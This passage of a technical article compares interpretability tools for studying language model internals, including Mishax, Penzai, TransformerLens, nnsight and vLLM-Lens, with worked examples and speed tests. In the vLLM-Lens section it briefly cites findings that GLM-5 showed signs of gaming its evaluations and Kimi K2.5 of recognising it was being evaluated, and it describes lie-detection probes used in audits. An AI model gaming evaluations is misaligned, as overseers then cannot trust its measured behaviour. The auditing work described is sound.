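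On 31 July 2024, the team released the rest of its software as Mishax. The library has two parts, one for patching syntax trees and one for greenlet loops, and comes with an example for Google's Gemma models. It requires only two packages, greenlet and a small utility for immutable dictionaries, and does not require JAX. In the instructions, Google DeepMind advises using patches in moderation because careless use can make code harder to maintain.

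### Penzai: the model as an editable tree

Daniel Johnson, who was at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, approached the problem from the other end. Adding access points to existing code is unnecessary if the model consists of parts that users can rearrange themselves. In Penzai, a model is a tree. It contains transformer blocks, which contain attention and feedforward layers, which contain single operations such as multiplying by a matrix. The order of the parts matches the order of the computation. The toy model's feedforward block would look like this:

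```
FeedForward
    Linear           (multiply by W_in)
    Elementwise      (apply the nonlinear function)
    Linear           (multiply by W_out)
```

Users edit the tree with selectors, which find parts by type or position. To silence the second neuron, a researcher writes a small layer that sets it to zero and inserts it after the nonlinear function:

```
edited = select(feedforward block of layer 5)
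             .at_instances_of(Elementwise)
             .insert_after(Silence(neuron 2))
```

Editing a model in Penzai produces a modified copy and leaves the original unchanged. Because the copy has a different structure, JAX compiles a new program for it instead of reusing the old one with an outdated hook. To read activations, the researcher inserts a layer that stores its input in a variable. Penzai can convert these variables into ordinary inputs and outputs before compilation.

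Attention is more complicated because data takes several routes through it. A Penzai tutorial (2024) includes the code for Penzai's attention part, which does no arithmetic itself and only passes data between five smaller parts. A user can insert something between any two of them. A companion tool, Treescope, displays the model's tree with pictures of its arrays. The displayed text contains enough detail to rebuild the model's structure, even after edits.

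Penzai also names the axes of its arrays. For example, the neurons' activations for a batch have three axes: text, token and neuron. In most libraries, a researcher has to remember the order of the axes, and picking the wrong one may erase the second token instead of the second neuron. In Penzai, the researcher selects the axis by name. Penzai then applies an ordinary JAX function along that axis and repeats this for every position on the other axes, so it does not need its own version of each function.

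Some edits are difficult to make with hooks. A hook receives the numbers that a layer computed, but linearizing a layer means replacing the layer itself with a straight-line approximation. If f is the layer and a is the input on which the researcher bases the approximation, the replacement computes:

```
f_linear(x) = f(a) + J(a) · (x − a)
```

J(a) is the matrix of f's derivatives at a, which shows how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Suppose the toy model's nonlinear function sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. At input a, the second neuron receives 3 and has an activation of 3. If it receives −1 for another text, the real neuron's activation is 0, so it adds nothing to the residual stream. The linear version has an activation of −1 and adds −1 × (0, 2) = (0, −2). The difference between the two is the effect of the nonlinearity, so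 a researcher can separate the linear part of a layer's effect from the rest. JAX can compute the derivatives automatically, and Penzai has a ready-made part that puts the approximation into the model.

JAX is an advantage here because it handles communication between TPUs. Johnson's tutorial on Gemma 7B, in which users look for attention heads that copy repeated text, therefore runs every step, including edits, across several TPUs. For a lab with this setup, switching to PyTorch would have drawbacks as well as benefits.

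### Do Johnson's criticisms of TransformerLens still hold?

In 2024, Johnson criticized TransformerLens for making users manage the global state of hooks and for not supporting efficient text sampling or computation on several devices.

The complaint about global state is still partly true. TransformerLens stores hooks on the model object, but it also has a function that attaches them for a single forward pass and then removes them, so users who use only that function don't have to remove hooks themselves.

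To generate text efficiently, the generation function in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge* module now stores the intermediate results of attention for earlier tokens by default, instead of recomputing them for each new token. If a researcher also wants the activations, the library runs the finished text through the model again. Johnson's point that TransformerLens lacked this feature is therefore out of date, though the library may still be much slower than a dedicated inference engine.

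TransformerLens' support for multiple devices has varied between versions. The developers described it as "still experimental" in the version 2.14 notes in *Releases*. In April 2026, Larson left the option out of version 3.0's new loading method and planned to add it later. A migration guide still describes it as unfinished, but the guide is probably out of date, since the current interface has options for splitting a model across GPUs with Hugging Face's software.

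Even if all three problems were solved, TransformerLens would still be a PyTorch library, so a researcher with a JAX model would first have to get a PyTorch version of the model and check that both versions gave the same scores.

### Rebuilding a model or patching it

Penzai and Mishax are both made for JAX researchers, but they require different work when a lab has a new model.

| | Penzai | Mishax |
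|---|---|---|
| Model code | Rebuilt from Penzai's parts | The original |
| Work for a new design | Arrange the parts and convert the weights | Write patches for the lines of interest |
| Work after the original code changes | Update the rebuilt version and compare scores | Repair patches that no longer match |
| Kinds of edit | Insert, remove or replace any part of the tree | Change activations in a loop, or replace source code |

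A source patch can in principle do anything, including replacing a layer with a linear approximation, but the user has to write it in the style of the model's codebase. Penzai's edits work on any model built from Penzai's parts. However, models rebuilt from those parts can contain errors. According to Google DeepMind's *Releases*, Penzai's developers fixed the conversion of Llama and Mistral models in December 2024 because it mishandled one setting of the position encoding, which keeps track of the order of tokens. Such bugs were also one reason TransformerLens switched to wrapping existing models.

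Rebuilding is reasonable for published models, whose designs rarely change after release, but much less attractive for a codebase that engineers change every day. A frontier lab's own models are more likely to come from such a codebase, so Mishax seems the better fit for them.

Neither public project is very active. Mishax's repository had 19 commits (recorded sets of changes), 15 of them by Kramár, with no numbered releases and no recorded update after about mid-2025. Penzai's newest release, version 0.2.5, came out on 8 April 2025 and only fixed a broken test. Google DeepMind's page on the Python Package Index still offered that version in November 2026, with a note that Penzai is not an officially supported Google product. Penzai's developers added support for Gemma 2 in August 2024 but do not mention Gemma 3 in any release notes. By May 2025, one person had made about 89% of Penzai's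 75 commits, according to Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects.

Anyone who builds on Penzai or Mishax depends on one or two maintainers. The same is true of some community libraries; TransformerLens, for example, changed its main maintainer in February 2026, two months before its largest release. But a lab that relies on its own tool at least employs the people who can repair it.

### Gemma Scope 2 and the question of Gemini

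Changes to Mishax's public code are a poor guide to how much Google DeepMind uses the tool. The company published Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2, collections of sparse autoencoders and related networks, for outside researchers. The notes accompanying *Gemma Scope* call Mishax "a GDM internal tool" that the team used to expose the activations inside Gemma 2. The notes for Gemma Scope 2 use the same phrase when describing work on Gemma 3. Mishax had been open source for more than a year by then, so "internal" presumably refers to its origin. Gemma Scope 2 came out in December 2025, months after the last recorded change to the public code. Either the code needed no more work or the team was changing a private copy.

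For the second project, the team stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained networks with more than one trillion parameters in total, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). That much data is 1,100 times the 100 terabytes that Anthropic reportedly had to shuffle in 2024, and sending it over the 10-gigabit connection from the previous section would take almost three years. The networks for studying the Gemma 3 family have at least 37 times as many parameters as its largest model, which has 27 billion.

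The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025) says that the engineering was harder than for the first version, partly because some of the new networks cover several layers at once. Each batch of training data for these networks must include activations from all the layers they cover, so batch size grows in proportion to the number of layers. As at Anthropic, instrumentation was a small part of the data pipeline.

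Gemma is a good test of the reasons for building in-house because two of them, secrecy and model size, hardly apply. Its weights and reference model code are public, so its architecture is not secret. Even the 27-billion-parameter model needs only 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on one large GPU. The team still used its own tool. Framework lock-in explains this well, since a PyTorch library would have required a second version of each model and a way to feed its activations into the rest of the team's software. Habit could also explain it, because the team had been working with this software since at least April 2024.

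No public source shows Penzai or Mishax running on Gemini. The 2024 progress update describes using Gemini to help study a small model. The team showed Gemini Ultra the texts that activated one of the small model's features and asked what they had in common. If the team uses either tool on Gemini's own activations, it is more likely Mishax, because Mishax's patching requires only access to the source code, whereas using Penzai would require rebuilding each unpublished Gemini design from Penzai's parts.

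## What the code of the open libraries requires from a model

One argument is that labs do not use open libraries because their architectures are proprietary, and only their own staff could fit a library to an unpublished design. This argument is stronger for libraries that reimplement each model than for those that wrap the existing one, because reimplementation requires far more from each new design.

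### How Nanda rebuilt Garcon's ideas in the open

Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens after he left Anthropic's interpretability team and began independent research. In the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, he recalls finding excellent open software for training and running models but very little for examining their internals. He modelled the library's core features on Garcon, Anthropic's internal tool, and hoped to open the field to people outside organizations with "real infrastructure". If Anthropic had adopted TransformerLens, it would have replaced Garcon with a public tool built on the same ideas.

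Nanda borrowed Garcon's probe points. An ordinary PyTorch hook acts on a module, but TransformerLens puts a hook point around each activation, including those in the middle of a module.

In the notebook, Nanda uses this to switch off one attention head in GPT-2 Small, an early open model from OpenAI. Each attention block in this model has 12 heads, which work in parallel. The hook sets one head's values in the first layer to zero, which raises the model's average loss on a sentence from 3.999 to 5.453. The model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 1.8% before the change and 0.4% after it.

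TransformerLens used one general transformer class, HookedTransformer, for every model, with settings for the ways published models differ. To load GPT-2 or Llama, the library rearranged the original weights to fit this class and ran its own code instead of the model's original code. Every model therefore had the same hook names, so an experiment that read `blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern` in one model could read it in another.

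### Folding layer normalization into the weights

By default, HookedTransformer also changed the weights to make them easier to interpret. The most important change concerns layer normalization, one of the scaling steps that the equations in the first section left out. In GPT-2, each block applies it to the residual stream before doing anything else. For a token's vector x, it computes:

```
z      = (x − mean of x) / (standard deviation of x)
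output = γ ⊙ z + β
```

The model learns γ and β during training, and ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. The block then multiplies the output by a matrix W and adds a bias b. These steps can be rearranged:

```
W(γ ⊙ z + β) + b  =  (W diag γ) z + (Wβ + b)
```

Here diag γ is a matrix with γ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The library can therefore use a method called folding, which stores W diag γ as the new matrix and Wβ + b as the new bias, so the normalization step only has to calculate z.

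Suppose the toy model's residual stream is (6, 2) when it enters the feedforward block. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 2, so z is (1, −1). Let γ be (2, 0.5) and β be (1, 0), and let the second neuron have weights (1, 2) and a bias of 1:

```
original:  γ ⊙ z + β = (3, −0.5)
           neuron 2  = 1 × 3 + 2 × (−0.5) + 1 = 3

folded:    weights   = (1 × 2, 2 × 0.5) = (2, 1)
           bias      = 1 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 1 = 2
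           neuron 2  = 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) + 2 = 3
```

The neuron's activation is 3 either way, but the original weights make it look as if the neuron responds twice as strongly to the second number in the residual stream as to the first. The folded weights, which include the effect of γ, show the reverse.

The drawback is that a hook on the normalization step's output now receives (1, −1) instead of (3, −0.5). HookedTransformer also changed the residual stream. Layer normalization subtracts the mean, so adding the same amount to every entry of x has no effect on later layers. The library therefore removed the mean by centring the weights that write to the residual stream. The toy block's output of (0.5, 6) has a mean of 3.25, so it becomes (−2.75, 2.75). A third change shifts all of a token's next-token scores by the same amount, which doesn't change the probabilities.

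Many newer models, including Llama, use RMS normalization, a simpler method that does not subtract the mean, so centring would change what they compute. The instructions in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing* module are therefore to fold only γ for these models and to turn off the steps for biases and centring.

Researchers need processed weights for some analyses and the original weights for others. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends processed weights for estimating how much each part of a model contributes to the final scores, because the raw weights give wrong answers. In a tutorial for Tuned Lens, which tracks how a model's prediction develops from layer to layer, users have to turn folding off because the tool applies the last normalization step itself. A sparse autoencoder trained on the original residual stream could also give wrong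 results if it received the centred version.

### The cost of rewriting each model

Every new model design had to fit into HookedTransformer or become an extension of it. TransformerLens covered about two dozen model families when version 2.0 came out, and Larson reports that requests for more models kept piling up. The main file alone contained 827 statements in May 2026, according to TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026).

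The more serious risk is that a rewritten model runs without errors but computes something slightly different. Gemma, for example, multiplies each token's starting vector by the square root of the number of entries in the vector. Forgetting this step in the invented model with a residual stream 12,288 numbers wide would make the starting vectors about 111 times too small, which someone would soon notice. An error in the tiny constant that normalization adds to avoid dividing by zero is easier to miss. Models that otherwise look identical store this constant under different names, so a programmer may load the wrong value.

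Rounding also causes small differences, and a small bug can look just like rounding. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* gives a rule of thumb for comparing the library's output with Hugging Face's. With 32-bit numbers, the largest difference is usually below 0.00005, and a difference of 0.0001 or more is suspicious. The developers recommend repeating the comparison with 64-bit numbers, because a difference caused by rounding will shrink by about eight orders of magnitude, while one caused by a bug will stay the same.

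Some models amplify small numerical differences that would be harmless in others. In Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral, each feedforward layer contains eight smaller networks called experts, and a router picks the two with the highest scores for each token. If the second- and third-ranked experts score 1.0001 and 1.0000, an error of 0.0002 can swap them and send the token through a different expert. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that errors in Mixtral's final output scores had a standard deviation of about 0.002 in half precision, more than for other models.

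Having a proprietary architecture was a good reason not to adopt this generation of the library. A lab with an unusual, unpublished design would have had to extend HookedTransformer in a private copy, convert its model's weights, and do as much upkeep as a forked codebase needs.

### How nnsight wraps a model

nnsight avoids most of this work by running the model's own code. It wraps every PyTorch module in the model and gives users access to the module's inputs, outputs and gradients. With nnsight, a researcher could silence the toy neuron roughly like this:

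```
with model.trace(text):
    neurons = model.layers[5].mlp.down_proj.input
    neurons[2] = 0
    scores = model.output.save()
```

`down_proj` is Llama's name for the module that multiplies the neurons' activations by W_out. No module in Llama outputs those activations, because the feedforward block computes them by multiplying the outputs of two modules. A user who knows the code can still access them as the input to `down_proj`.

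The lines inside the block do not run immediately. In the version that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, nnsight records them as an intervention graph, a list of operations and the connections between them. When the block ends, nnsight joins this graph to the model's own computation and runs both together:

1. The model runs normally until the input to `down_proj` exists.
2. A connection called a getter passes that value to the researcher's operations.
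3. These operations replace the second entry with zero.
4. A setter passes the result back, and the model continues with it.
5. After the run, nnsight returns whatever the researcher marked with `save`.

Because the operations run during the forward pass, a researcher can double the neuron's activation in one run, instead of the two that Google DeepMind's masked injection needed. A researcher cannot use a value from layer 8 to change layer 5 in the same pass, because layer 8 depends on layer 5 and the graph must not contain loops. nnsight can also check array sizes before the run with PyTorch's placeholder tensors, which catches many mistakes without using the model.

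Some values are computed inside a module and never appear in its inputs or outputs. A common example is the attention pattern, the weights that determine how much each token takes from every earlier one. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) describes how nnsight's `source` feature accesses such values through the intermediate variables in the module's code. This is more fragile than using the module's inputs and outputs, because it stops working if someone renames the variable.

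The values a library can read also depend on how the model computes attention. Fast methods such as FlashAttention never store the full attention pattern, so a library cannot read it, and researchers who want to see it have to use a slower method that does store it. This is true whether or not the model's design is secret.

nnsight requires no code for each architecture. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that it supports custom PyTorch models and 217 basic tensor operations. Someone at a lab could pass it an unpublished PyTorch model, print the names of its modules and start attaching interventions the same day, as long as the model ran as an ordinary PyTorch program. No one outside would have to learn anything about the design.

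### NDIF, a public relative of Garcon's server

An intervention graph can also run on another machine. If the researcher adds `remote=True` to the first line of the block, nnsight sends the graph to NDIF, a service that keeps large open-weight models loaded. Many researchers can share one copy of a model, so they do not each have to find enough GPUs, load the weights and split them among machines.

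Garcon's server worked much like NDIF's, but it accepted whole Python functions. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe NDIF as accepting graphs that it can check and combine with other users' requests.

NDIF is open source, so a lab could in principle run a private copy with its own models, once its engineers had connected it to the lab's other software.

### Shared names for different models

Wrapping preserves the model's behaviour but also its programmers' choice of names. Hugging Face distributes most open models through a Python library called Transformers, in which each design has its own code. A few of the differences appear in the examples in TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Specification*:

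| Part of the model | GPT-2 | Llama | TransformerLens name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack of layers | `transformer.h` | `model.layers` | `blocks` |
| Attention inputs | `c_attn`, one combined matrix | `q_proj`, `k_proj` and `v_proj` | `qkv` for GPT-2; `q`, `k` and `v` for Llama |
| Matrix W_out | `mlp.c_proj` | `mlp.down_proj` | `mlp.out` |
| Last normalization | `transformer.ln_f` | `model.norm` | `ln_final` |

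Code written for GPT-2 in plain nnsight will not find the layers in Llama. Updates to Transformers can also break working experiments. Dumas gives the example of version 4.54, in which the layers of Llama and Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba, began to return a single array instead of a tuple (a short list) containing the array. Before the update, taking the first item of the output gave the activations for the whole batch of texts. Afterward, the same code gave the activations for only the first text and raised no error.

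pyvene, another PyTorch library, handles names through its format for interventions. Dumas calls it declarative, meaning that the researcher describes the change and leaves the procedure to the library. To replace the output of the toy model's feedforward block with zeros, the description might look like this:

```
{ layer: 5,  component: "feedforward output",  replace with: (0, 0) }
```

Researchers can store or share such a schema separately from the code that carries it out. But someone still has to specify which module "feedforward output" refers to in each architecture, so a new one needs at least a table of names.

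nnterp is a thin layer on top of nnsight that supplies such a table. It renames modules when it loads a model, so `model.layers_output[5]` works for GPT-2, Llama and Gemma alike and always gives the array, whatever the original code returns. For a design it does not recognize, a user fills in a short configuration with the original names of the layers, attention, feedforward block, last normalization step and output matrix. Access to the attention pattern takes more work, because the user has to find the right line in the code and write a small function for it.

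nnterp then runs tests on the loaded model. It checks that outputs have the expected shapes, that attention weights add up to 1, that an intervention changes the output, and that skipping layers has plausible effects. Dumas says that these tests caught the problem with version 4.54 on the day it appeared. They are sanity checks, and he warns that they can miss subtle bugs.

According to the abstract of Dumas' paper, nnterp covers more than 50 model variants from 16 architecture families, though a later section gives 21 families. An appendix lists 26 model classes that passed testing, four of them without full support for attention patterns. When Dumas wrote the paper, nnterp had no standard names for the neurons' activations or for the queries, keys and values inside attention, so users who wanted these had to use nnsight and the original names.

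### What TransformerLens 3 gave up and what it kept

TransformerLens 3 takes a similar approach. Its new class, TransformerBridge, runs Hugging Face's code and puts hook points around the modules. An adapter for each architecture maps TransformerLens' names to the original ones. Version 3.0 came with adapters for 48 architectures, and TransformerLens now lists more than 9,000 models in over 50 families. The developers recommend the bridge for all new work. HookedTransformer still runs, but they have deprecated it and plan to remove it in the next major version.

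Nanda's design depended on rewriting every model in one clear form. Its maintainers conceded that they could not keep up with published models, even though they had the code. Outsiders could not have rewritten unpublished models, because they would not have had the code.

The bridge also offers less control than HookedTransformer, which could start a forward pass in the middle of the model, for example at layer 50, to avoid recomputing earlier layers that an intervention did not affect. The bridge cannot do this because Hugging Face's code contains the loop over the layers, and the TransformerLens developers judged every workaround too fragile.

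TransformerLens now loads the raw weights by default. Users who want folding and centring call a function that changes the weights in memory, and they have to reload the model to undo it. Problems in Hugging Face's code can also affect TransformerLens. For example, the `transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures` package includes a patch for Apertus, an open model whose loading code clashed with version 5 of Transformers. The patch can be removed once Hugging Face fixes the original code.

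Researchers keep most of the features that made TransformerLens popular. They can still save all activations with one command, attach hooks to named points and patch values between runs. The old names still work alongside the new ones. According to TransformerLens, many projects need to change only the line that loads the model, and add one more line if they depend on processed weights.

The shared hook names work best for models whose designs resemble earlier ones. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 store attention keys and values together in compressed form, so the usual separate hook points for the inputs to queries, keys and values are not available. In other models, such as OLMo 2, normalization comes after the attention block instead of before it, so a hook with a familiar name receives a different quantity.

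The bridge has not eliminated reimplementation either, because some of its components repeat the attention calculation in TransformerLens' own code to expose the values inside it. With Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, this code at first applied the position encoding to the wrong pairs of numbers, and the scores differed from the original's by up to 13.6. A contributor found and fixed the error while adding support for the model.

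### Could a lab use these libraries on a secret design?

A lab could write an adapter and keep it private, on its own machines. TransformerLens' *External Architecture Adapter Registration* explains how to put one in a separate package, without copying or changing the library. When a user loads a model, TransformerLens reads the architecture's name from a configuration file in Hugging Face's format and looks for an adapter registered under that name.

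The maintainers had such users in mind. When Bryce Meyer, then the main maintainer, asked for funding on the crowdfunding site Manifund in 2025, he wrote that the bridge would accept any PyTorch module and would help with research in "closed environments", where people may not be studying models from Hugging Face. Nanda funded two months of the work. Labs can use the bridge in this way, but this does not show that any has.

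An adapter records settings such as the type of normalization, maps the names of the model's components, and gives rules for rearranging the weights. The mapping for Llama in TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Creation Guide* has 16 entries and takes up 34 lines. TransformerLens describes the work as "mostly bookkeeping", at least for models that resemble existing ones. The guide warns that the biggest waste of time is writing code before understanding the architecture, which should not be a problem for the engineers who designed the model.

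Suppose a lab's secret model is a Llama-like transformer with an extra memory block in each layer. The lab's engineers could copy the library's mapping for Llama, change the names, and use the existing components for the attention and feedforward blocks. They would have to write a new component for the memory block, or at least add a basic hook point for its output. The most secret part of a design would probably require the most work, but the engineers could access the rest of the model before finishing that work.

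The requirements of the libraries, for a lab that has an unpublished model, compare as follows:

| Library | What the model must look like | What the lab must write |
|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens 2 | A design that HookedTransformer can express | Weight conversion, plus new model code for anything unusual |
| nnsight | PyTorch modules | Nothing beyond the experiment |
| nnterp | PyTorch modules in a standard transformer layout | A few names, plus a function for attention patterns |
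| TransformerLens 3 | PyTorch modules, normally in Hugging Face's format | An adapter, plus new components for anything unusual |

Every row in the table depends on PyTorch, so a lab whose models exist only in JAX would again have to do the main work of reimplementation. Hugging Face's format is a smaller obstacle, because a lab can write the configuration file itself or, according to TransformerLens' documentation, create the bridge directly from a PyTorch module, an adapter and a tokenizer.

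A lab that keeps its architecture secret can therefore still adopt an open library, but it gets less from doing so.

### What the community cannot do for a secret model

Somebody outside the lab often writes the adapter for a published model, and other users test it. TransformerLens has a tool that compares an adapter's results with those of Hugging Face's version in several stages, from single components to generated text. The developers recommend testing up to five models per architecture, preferably with no more than 7 billion parameters each, and publish which models have passed. If a user later finds a mistake, everyone gets the correction.

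A lab could run the same tests privately, with its own code as the reference. But nobody outside the lab could write its adapter, notice a mistake in it or repair it after an update. Asking for help could also be awkward, because a useful bug report might reveal how the model works.

A lab with a private adapter would still benefit from corrections to the shared code, such as the fix for a bug in the bridge that could leave dropout on when it should have been off. Contributors found the bug while adding support for ByteDance's Seed-OSS model. Dropout sets random activations to zero during training, so affected models gave different results each time they ran.

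Updates also create maintenance work. The developers may remove the old hook names in version 4.0, and a change in Transformers can break an adapter without warning. The maintainers do much of this work for public models, but a lab would have to test its private adapters against each new version, or stay on an old version and miss later fixes.

### An adapter or a tool of one's own

Adapters take little code. If a complete adapter took about three times as many lines as Llama's mapping, which is a guess, a lab could write ten of them before reaching the 1,000 lines of Garcon. This comparison favors TransformerLens because Garcon's code also starts model servers and coordinates many GPUs, and a lab that used TransformerLens would still have to build or adapt something for these jobs.

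Writing adapters is also becoming less work. In April 2026, Larson was developing a tool that would use Anthropic's Claude to draft an adapter from the name of a Hugging Face architecture. Contributors have since used Claude to add more than 20 adapters in one update. Labs have better access to such models than the maintainers do, so the work of adapting a library to a new design is a weaker reason to avoid open libraries than it was in 2022.

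But the same help also makes it easier to build a private tool. The maintainers of an open library have to write adapters that describe somebody else's code, while a lab that controls its model code can name an activation in the line that computes it, as Garcon's probe points and Google DeepMind's patches do. The name then works in every model that shares the code. The lab's engineers may object to the extra lines, as Kramár feared, but the lab does not have to convert its model to Hugging Face's format or keep up with somebody else's releases.

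Adopting an open library would also help new researchers, many of whom already know TransformerLens and could run published experiments with few changes. A lab can get part of this benefit by giving its own tool similar names and commands. This should not be difficult for Anthropic, because TransformerLens took many of its ideas from Garcon, Anthropic's internal tool.

Google DeepMind uses Mishax on Gemma even though all three current libraries cover at least some Gemma models, which suggests that secrecy matters less than the rest of a lab's software. An open library is attractive because outsiders work on it for free, and a lab loses that help with its unpublished models. But the libraries also need the model to be an ordinary PyTorch program, and that requirement is harder to meet. A frontier model may run in code that splits every layer across many chips and merges operations for speed,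 which leaves a wrapper far fewer complete activations to intercept.

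## Tools built and timed outside the labs for trillion-parameter models

Code that splits layers and merges operations for speed is usually part of an inference engine. Groups outside the frontier labs that have added hooks to open-source engines include Goodfire, the UK AI Security Institute, IBM, the interpretability website Neuronpedia and two university teams. They all work on open-weight models, so model secrecy cannot explain why they wrote new tools when TransformerLens and nnsight already existed. Most give speed as a reason, and several timed their tools against the older ones.

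### How an inference engine defeats a simple hook

An inference engine first processes many tokens of the prompt at once (prefill), then generates the answer one token at a time, with a new forward pass for each (decode). Engines such as SGLang and vLLM speed up this work in ways that a hook written for a research library is not designed to handle. Goodfire encountered four of these optimizations.

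One is continuous batching, in which the engine adds requests to the current batch as they arrive. A research library typically stores activations in an array with a separate row of tokens for each text. The engine puts the tokens of all the texts end to end in one long list. Suppose text A has three tokens and text B has two, and a researcher wants to silence the toy model's second neuron at B's first token:

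```
research library:   n[text B, token 1, neuron 2] = 0

inference engine:   rows 1 to 5 = A1, A2, A3, B1, B2
                    n[row 4, neuron 2] = 0
```

By the next pass, text A may have finished and text C may have joined, so row 4 may belong to something else. The hook has to look up the right row in the engine's records on every pass.

Chunked prefill makes this harder. The engine cuts long prompts into pieces and runs them in separate passes to limit memory use. If each piece has 2,000 tokens, token 4,500 arrives as token 500 of the third piece. A hook that counts from the start of each pass will record the wrong position for it.

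Tensor parallelism causes the partial-sum problem described in the first section. Goodfire ran its model on eight GPUs. Hooks on all eight would save eight partial vectors if they ran before the GPUs combined their sums, and eight identical copies of the full vector if they ran afterwards.

The fourth obstacle is CUDA graphs. CUDA is Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs, and a CUDA graph is a recorded sequence of GPU operations that the engine can replay without returning to the Python code. Replay saves the most time during decode, when each pass has so little work that the time to launch the operations becomes significant. Python hooks don't run during replay because, as with a compiled JAX function, the Python code they are attached to doesn't run. Hooks work again if the engine runs without CUDA graphs, but the engine then loses much of its speed.

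### Goodfire's fork of SGLang

Goodfire wanted to train a sparse autoencoder on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters. The team judged that training would take billions of tokens, though tens of millions can be enough for a small model. It chose SGLang over vLLM because it expected that it would have to change less code.

Two decisions kept the changes small. The training data could consist of texts prepared in advance, so the team needed only prefill and could do without CUDA graphs. The team also read the residual stream just after each feedforward block had added its output, when the GPUs had exchanged their partial sums and each held the complete vector. This does not work for the neurons' activations, which stay divided among the GPUs.

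The forward pass must not wait while the software writes data to disk, so Goodfire split the job into steps that run at their own pace:

1. During the pass, the engine copies the activation to a reserved area of the same GPU's memory. This is fast because the data does not leave the GPU.
2. The engine adds a small record to a queue in the computer's main memory. The record gives the location of the copy, the tokens it covers and a signal for when the copy is complete.
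3. A separate thread waits for the signal and moves the activation to main memory.
4. Another thread sorts the activations by text, labels each with its position, compresses them and writes them to disk.

The last step undoes the effects of batching and chunking. It also has to account for the engine's current phase, because some of SGLang's internal fields have different meanings in prefill and decode.

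The team saved one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens, which took up about 33 terabytes after compression, or 11,000 bytes per token. A node (a server with eight GPUs) processed 14,000 tokens per second while saving them. The times are easy to check:

```
ten nodes:              3,000,000,000 / (10 × 14,000) =     21,429 s ≈ 6 hours
100 tokens per second:  3,000,000,000 / 100           = 30,000,000 s ≈ 347 days
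```

Goodfire gives the second figure as more than a year, which is slightly too high. It is also a poor comparison, because 100 tokens per second is an example of a slow speed, not a measurement on ten nodes. Elsewhere in the same post, Goodfire estimates that a more naive method would take closer to a week on the same hardware, about 28 times as long as six hours. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, running 80 GPUs would cost about $27,000 instead of $1,000. A company could afford that once, but probably not for every layer and every new model.

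Goodfire later built steering on top of the same fork, which let it turn features up or down while the model was reasoning. Goodfire has not published how long the same job takes in unmodified SGLang, so the time added by saving the activations is unknown.

The fork also has to keep up with the engine. Luu (2026), in *Keeping vLLM Production Quality*, counts 1,918 changes to vLLM in June 2026, or 64 a day. At that rate, a fork of vLLM would fall behind almost ten times as fast as the fork in the invented example from Google DeepMind's section, which fell 200 changes behind in a month. Goodfire uses SGLang, not vLLM, but its preference for small changes makes sense in any codebase that changes at a similar pace.

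### vLLM-Lens and its speed tests

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, avoided a fork by writing a plugin, which it released in April 2026 and described in *vLLM-Lens* (2026). The developers wanted to study the largest open models because some behaviour may not appear in smaller ones. They cite Read and colleagues, who found signs that GLM-5 was gaming its evaluations and that Kimi K2.5 was aware of being evaluated, but did not find such signs in smaller models.

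They also wanted to combine ordinary conversations with interpretability in one audit. Previously, researchers often generated text in vLLM and then loaded the model again in Hugging Face's Transformers library to examine its activations.

vLLM-Lens lets a researcher attach an instruction to a normal vLLM request, such as to return the residual stream after layer 21 or to add a steering vector there. The plugin reads vLLM's record of where each request's tokens begin and applies the instruction only to that request's tokens. One batch can therefore contain a request with steering, another with a probe (a small classifier that reads some property from an activation) and a third with neither.

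The plugin applies steering on every GPU that shares a layer, because each GPU holds a copy of the residual stream and the copies must stay identical. It captures activations on only one of those GPUs. Like Goodfire, the developers chose to work at the point where tensor parallelism is easiest to handle.

The main speed test generated 1,000 completions with OPT-30B, Meta's 30-billion-parameter model, and saved one layer's residual stream for every token. It used default settings, and for libraries that needed a fixed batch size, the size started at 512 and was halved until the run fit in memory.

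| Software | Time, with vLLM-Lens as 1 |
|---|---|
| Plain vLLM, saving nothing | about 0.8 |
| vLLM-Lens | 1 |
| Hugging Face Transformers | 8.1 |
| nnsight's vLLM version, 0.6.3 | 10.6 |
| TransformerLens | 44.8 |

A job that takes vLLM-Lens an hour would take TransformerLens almost two days. The developers do not say which version of TransformerLens they used, and that same month TransformerLens switched from reimplementing models to wrapping them.

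nnsight also used vLLM, yet it was slower than Transformers, which is not designed for high-speed serving. A fast engine is evidently not enough if the hooks slow it down. The developers attribute most of the gap to problems that nnsight's maintainers were already fixing. In a provisional test with the corrected code, nnsight matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU but took 1.9 times as long on four.

One set of changes to nnsight, an open library, removed most of a tenfold difference in speed. Readers who saw only the main result might have concluded that nnsight's design could not work at this speed.

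The developers also caution that they tuned vLLM-Lens on Isambard, the British computing cluster where they ran the comparison, and that they did not test nnsight's remote service. But the test may understate the advantage of vLLM-Lens in a real audit, where researchers apply different operations to different requests at the same time.

OPT-30B is small enough for one GPU, so the developers ran a second test on larger models. They applied three lie-detection probes to 371 samples, using nodes with four Nvidia H100 GPUs each:

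| Model | Parameters (billions) | Nodes | GPUs | Time (min:s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 | 1 | 2 | 1:58 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 120 | 1 | 4 | 1:56 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 | 4 | 16 | 3:22 |
| GLM 5 | 745 | 5 | 20 | 5:43 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,000 | 4 | 16 | 4:26 |

The three largest models needed pipeline parallelism, which gives each machine a different group of layers, as well as tensor parallelism within each machine. Kimi K2.5 took just over twice as long as Gemma 3, although it used eight times as many GPUs. At this size, an outside researcher can test an idea on the whole dataset in under five minutes.

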